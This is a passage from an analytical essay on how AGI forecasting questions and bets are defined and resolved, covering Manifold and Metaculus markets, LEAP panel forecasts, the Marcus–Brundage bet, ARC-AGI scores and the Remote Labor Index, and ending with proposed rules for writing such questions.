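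Barnett didn't fix the number of judges or participants, and both affect the result. With six people, a fifth is 1.2, so the AI would have to beat two of them. If there are five people and each judge independently has a 70% chance of ranking the AI last, the AI passes 15% of the time with ten judges and 51% of the time with two, because one favourable judge out of two is enough. A developer who wanted a pass would prefer a tiny panel, and the administrators would have to reject the test as badly designed.

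In October 2025, Metaculus showed a median of May 2029 from 175 forecasters, with the middle half of the probability between November 2026 and October 2033. Manifold's similar market, *AGI When?*, shows a mean year at the top of its page, which is easy to mistake for a median. A small chance of a very late date makes the mean later. At one point it was 2031, although a trader who added up the yearly probabilities found a 62% chance of 2029 or earlier.

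Traders on that market knew of no planned test, except perhaps one in 2029 for the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor. Judges might also recognise an AI by something unrelated to ability, such as its speed. To prevent this, the creator of another Manifold market proposed having the human participants pretend to be AI copies of themselves, while the organisers edit their typing and add delays, so that judges could identify the AI only by the abilities it lacks. A trader replied that the result was far from Turing's simple test and that nobody would ever run it.

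Even a better-organised test might not show how much an AI had changed the economy. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about a forecasting group's predictions, suggested that judges might still be able to tell an AI from a person long after it had transformed the economy. The commenter added that an AI that passed might change very little, because of regulation or because it cost more than a person.

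### A total above 95

Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses the Hendrycks score, which adds up points for ten abilities worth ten points each. A year resolves "yes" if a company has released a system to outside customers before that year begins and the system scores above 95%. Hendrycks and his co-authors can grade the system, or a third party can, using comparable methods. The score must be announced within six months of the system's release.

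Because the ability scores are added together, a system that cannot store memories could still get up to 90 points. The high threshold rules out such a system. To exceed 95, a system must lose fewer than five points in total, so it needs more than five in every ability. GPT-5 scored five or less in five of the ten. But one weak ability, such as speed, can now keep the question open on its own, as the game did for Aguirre's question.

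Grading is also a weak point. The market's description gives GPT-5 a score of 58%, while Hendrycks and colleagues give 57%. A one-point discrepancy is harmless at this level, but it could decide the market if a system scored around 95%.

In December 2025 Manifold traders gave a 12% chance of such a system before 2027, 44% before 2030 and 60% before 2032, which implies a median in the autumn of 2030. The chance before 2027 had been 19% in October, according to an earlier copy of the page, but with so few traders one person could have caused the drop. A trader asked whether "by" 2027 included 2027 itself, and the creator said it did not, so anyone who had assumed it did was misreading every deadline by a year.

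### How long a hard test stays hard

Question writers who replace a beaten test with a harder one need to estimate how long the new one will last. ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in March 2025, consists of grid puzzles whose rules must be worked out from a few examples. That April, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% and the average person 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025). In December, ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. TAAFT's *ARC-AGI-2* lists 85% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so the best AI score passed the average person's within twelve months of o3's result.

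ARC Prize also runs a contest with hidden puzzles, in which the winning programs have to run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, and that four teams passed 85%. In 2026, Metaculus users' median forecast for the best score any system would reach before 2027 was 96.5%, with the middle half of the probability between 94.4% and 98.3%. The question had come to cover only the last few points on a puzzle test, so its answer would reveal little about AGI.

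Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, lasted about half as long. Every leading system scored below 1% on it at launch, six months before Astra's September result (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*).

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, like Astra's, depended on the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of letting Sol keep its earlier reasoning and compress its long records. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup, but Sol solved all six levels with these settings. A forecasting question about a score on this test could have two defensible answers unless it names the setup.

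### Replacing a remote worker

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that a company could use much like a new employee who works from home. Manifold now has several markets on when these will exist.

Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* resolves "yes" if the public learns by 24 December 2027 that somebody has built something roughly equivalent, even for internal use only. Leopold Aschenbrenner's verdict decides the question if he gives one; otherwise the market's creator decides. Traders put the chance at 54% in September 2024. The word "roughly" is the weak point because it leaves much to the opinions of one or two people.

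The Manifold market whose creator proposed disguising the humans is about the exact year AGI will arrive, and he developed its rules in public. An AI must pass Barnett's expert test, but that is not enough, because it might pass and then lose track of what it is doing after a few hours. It must also commonly make sense to use the AI instead of hiring a person, so a system that is both slower and more expensive does not count. The creator had not decided how much cheaper a slow system must be, and asked people to keep asking questions before they traded. One of his suggestions was to set the bar at the median college-educated worker, because the cheapest remote work might be automated first. He planned to bet on the market himself, but promised to explain his ruling and to let someone else make the final decision if necessary.

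He also decided that an AI that could in principle do the work would not count until someone built it into a product that met the criteria. This rule could keep the question open for years.

Manifold's *Will AI automate all remote jobs* is much stricter. By 1 January 2027, AI must have fully automated every remote job that doesn't legally need a person. If a single specialist's job remained, the answer could still be "no", even if AI had automated millions of others. Traders gave this a 6% chance in July 2025.

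The Remote Labor Index is a collection of projects of the kind that companies give to freelancers. Its automation rate is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the human standard. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reports that the rate was 2.5% at first, and recommends mentioning this to anyone who predicts that AI will replace all remote workers within five years. That is poor advice, because o3's 3% on ARC-AGI-2 was little guide to the scores a year later.

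Traders also expected the score to rise well above 2.5%. On Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, their median for the end of 2026 was about 30%. On Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?*, a very small market, traders in March 2026 gave a 65% chance that this would happen in 2027. Together, the two markets imply a rise of about fifty percentage points within a year.

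The researchers left out customer service, project management and anything that needs live contact with people, because they thought these even harder to automate. A rate of 80% would not mean that AI could do 80% of remote work. The market on the 2026 score has another weakness. If the index gets a successor of comparable scope, the newest version counts. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2 but less than 0.5% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. If a successor to the index is that much harder, the market could resolve at a very low score even while AI was getting better at the work.

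### Would the company keep its programmers?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines an "automated coder" as AI that the leading AI company would keep using for coding even if it had to fire its human software engineers instead (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

This criterion is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose a company's programmers produce 100 units of work a month without AI, AI produces 120 without programmers, and the two together produce 400. The company would rather lose the programmers than the AI, so the AI counts as an automated coder. But firing the programmers would cut output by 280 units a month, so the company would have every reason to keep them.

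No company will face that choice, and only the company itself has the figures needed to guess what it would choose. The forecasters therefore decide for themselves whether the milestone has been met, and look for a measurable quantity that corresponds to it. They first used the time horizon estimated by the research organisation METR, which is the length, in hours of expert work, of the software tasks an AI completes at a given success rate. They concede that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough.

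In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). One reason was that time horizons seemed to be doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, had cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, that threefold cut brings the forecast forward by log₂ 3 × 4, or about six months, so roughly a third of the shift came from a new estimate of what the milestone requires.

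By August the group preferred to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers. It subtracts one from the speed-up and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. This method still needs a threshold that nobody can observe, the speed-up that corresponds to an automated coder. In an invented example, programmers work three times as fast with AI, so the number is two, and it doubles every six months. If an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 33, the milestone is four doublings, or two years, away. If it corresponds to 129, the wait is three years.

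Three months later, the forecasters were surprised by METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would have so large an effect by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a stronger milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define it as the point when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. An automated coder would presumably exist by then too.

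### What LEAP's 2050 means

The full wording of the AGI definition given to the LEAP panel in spring 2026 is even stricter, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A commercially available system must keep to the cost limit and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with people's performance in 2025, so the standard does not rise when workers get better tools.

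The 2050 median that Lee quotes assumes that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert put the probability of that at 80%. If it happens, the forecast is a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives unconditional chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, which puts even odds at about 2057. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

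The word "every" makes the definition very demanding. If there were 300 such occupations and a system had an independent 99% chance of meeting the standard in each, it would have only about a 5% chance of meeting it in all of them. A panel would probably overlook a failure in one occupation, but panelists have to guess how lenient their colleagues will be. A footnote to the institute's post describes the bar as "the top human performance", which is stricter than the 90th percentile, so readers may misunderstand what the panel predicted.

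It is also unclear who would vote, because Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey, while the question concerns an agreement that the median expert expects in 2050.

Questions about a panel's future opinion are easy to misread. For an earlier survey, panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The institute first reported these percentages as the probabilities of the scenarios. But a panelist certain that 30% of the panel would choose the fastest scenario would answer 30%, while giving it no chance of being the majority's choice. The institute revised its report after critics pointed this out. The AGI question avoids the problem because it asks for the probability of a majority.

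One advantage of LEAP over a Metaculus median is that the same people can answer the same question twice. In 2025 and 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale for comparing technologies. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. A change in who was forecasting cannot explain these increases.

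Even so, the panel seems to have underestimated the pace of progress. The median expert thought that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd found the same tendency among AI experts in general.

Lifland and colleagues forecast an event almost as broad as LEAP's, an AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, and gave it a 35–65% chance before 2028. The definitions are close enough that most of the gap between the two forecasts must come from a real disagreement about AI, though some may come from the six months of progress between them.

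### Ten tasks and a panel of judges

The bet between Marcus and Brundage, dated 30 December 2024, combines a list of tasks with human judgement. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage listed them as follows:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write obituaries and short biographies of *New York Times* quality without inventing anything.
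4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

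They describe four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as needing an expert, and four as at the limit of what the most capable people can do. To complete eight, an AI has to do at least two of the four hardest, so Brundage would lose the bet if AI only matched a good lawyer, programmer and journalist.

A panel that Marcus and Brundage both approve will decide, with broad discretion. The judges may ask whether a task was feasible by the deadline at modest cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody had tried it. Aguirre's question does not give its judges this freedom. Marcus and Brundage also rule out using ten completely separate systems, but they allow some tailoring to each task.

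Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so in a cash bet he would need to be 91% sure of winning to expect to break even. But each man will donate his stake whoever wins, and the result decides only who picks the charity, so the odds are weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they look. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance in January 2025.

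The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing, after Astra's release in September 2026, that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That is hard to defend for the fourth task, given Astra's results on unfamiliar games. For the tenth, Astra had formalized and checked the Navier–Stokes proof, but the clarified terms require success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Marcus and Brundage added that clarification after the mathematician Daniel Litt questioned how the task was set up. Judges will probably have more trouble with "Pulitzer-caliber", because human juries disagree about it every year.

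### Many questions in place of one

Metaculus has also tried to avoid defining AGI. In an index, an author picks a set of forecasting questions that bear on a vague subject, gives each a positive or negative weight, and combines the forecasts into one number between −100 and 100. Metaculus introduced the idea with an AGI Readiness Index. At a workshop, participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and chose what they would ask an oracle about the world just before then. They settled on eight questions, and each participant had ten points to distribute among them. A question about laws requiring AI companies to follow their own safety policies, with outside audits, tied for first with one about a public list of safety incidents.

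If a yes-or-no question at probability *p* counts as 100 × (2*p* − 1), audits at 70% contribute +40 and a public incident list at 30% contributes −40. With three times as much weight on audits, the index is (3 × 40 − 40) / 4 = 20. Two questions at 60% would also give 20, so the index doesn't show whether forecasters expect mild success everywhere or a failure somewhere. The paper acknowledges that weights can be entirely "vibes-based", and the figures in its published example are invented, so the example contains no forecast.

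The readiness index measures whether the world is prepared for AGI, and the workshop started from an assumed arrival date. An index of AGI itself could combine remote work, robotics, memory and economic growth, so that one slow test could not hold up the rest. But it would never resolve on a particular day, so it could not be used to date AGI's arrival.

### Tests, paid work or judges

A harder test is inexpensive to run and gives a clear date, but developers then work on it, and ARC-AGI-2 lasted about a year. Paid work is harder to fake because clients have a reason to notice bad results, but it lags behind ability because it also depends on law, prices and habit. Judges can refuse to count a trick that nobody foresaw, but the date they choose depends partly on when they change their minds.

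Paid work has the best chance of keeping its meaning, provided that the projects are new. The best evidence about AI abilities since 2023 has come from tasks that no system could have seen, such as Caplan's new midterm and the 2026 Olympiad problems. The trouble with most remote-work markets is that their rules are loose, and this can be fixed. The failures so far suggest these rules for writing a question:

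1. State in one sentence what the question is meant to find out, and make the title match the criteria. Administrators need this sentence when the wording is unclear.
2. Look up the best AI score, its recent trend and what competent people score, and check a sample of the answer key. Barnett would have spotted most of the faults in his bet this way.
3. Use tasks that somebody writes after the system's release.
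4. Fix the version of the test, the software around the model, the number of attempts and the budget.
5. Require a high share of the tasks, and avoid the word "every".
6. Name who will run the test and who will pay. If nobody runs it, let judges rule on whether a system could pass.
7. Choose judges who have no money on the answer.
8. Say what happens if the test disappears or its makers replace it, and date every later change to the text.

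### A remote-work question, rewritten

Manifold's market on the exact year of AGI could forecast when a company will be able to use AI instead of a person for ordinary remote work. Its rules could require a named research organisation to commission 400 remote jobs after a system's release, divided among kinds of work, including customer service and project management, in proportion to what employers spend on each. The AI and two professionals would each do every job once, from the same instructions. The AI's running costs could not exceed one professional's fee.

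The AI and two professionals would do the same jobs. Without knowing who did which work, clients would compare the AI's work and the second professional's with the first professional's. The question would resolve "yes" once the AI matched or beat the first professional at least 90% as often as the second professional did. If the second professional managed 60%, the AI would need 54%. The second professional's score shows how often clients turn down competent human work, which helps avoid setting a threshold that even a faultless system would miss, as happened with MMLU's Virology questions.

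With 400 jobs, chance could move each percentage by about five points either way, so an AI near the threshold would need a second round. At $500 a job, paying humans for 800 jobs would cost $400,000 per round. Blind comparison would also fail for customer service, because an honest AI would tell callers it is an AI if they asked. The organisers could count solved problems instead.

If nobody paid for a test round within a year of a strong system's release, three judges with no bets on the question could rule on whether the system would have passed. Their ruling would be less certain than a test result because they would have to rely on the developer's records and any similar tests.

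The rewritten question still would not test whether an AI can learn a job over months, which is where Astra is weakest. A question writer could add three-month job placements, but the developer would probably release a newer model before the placements ended.
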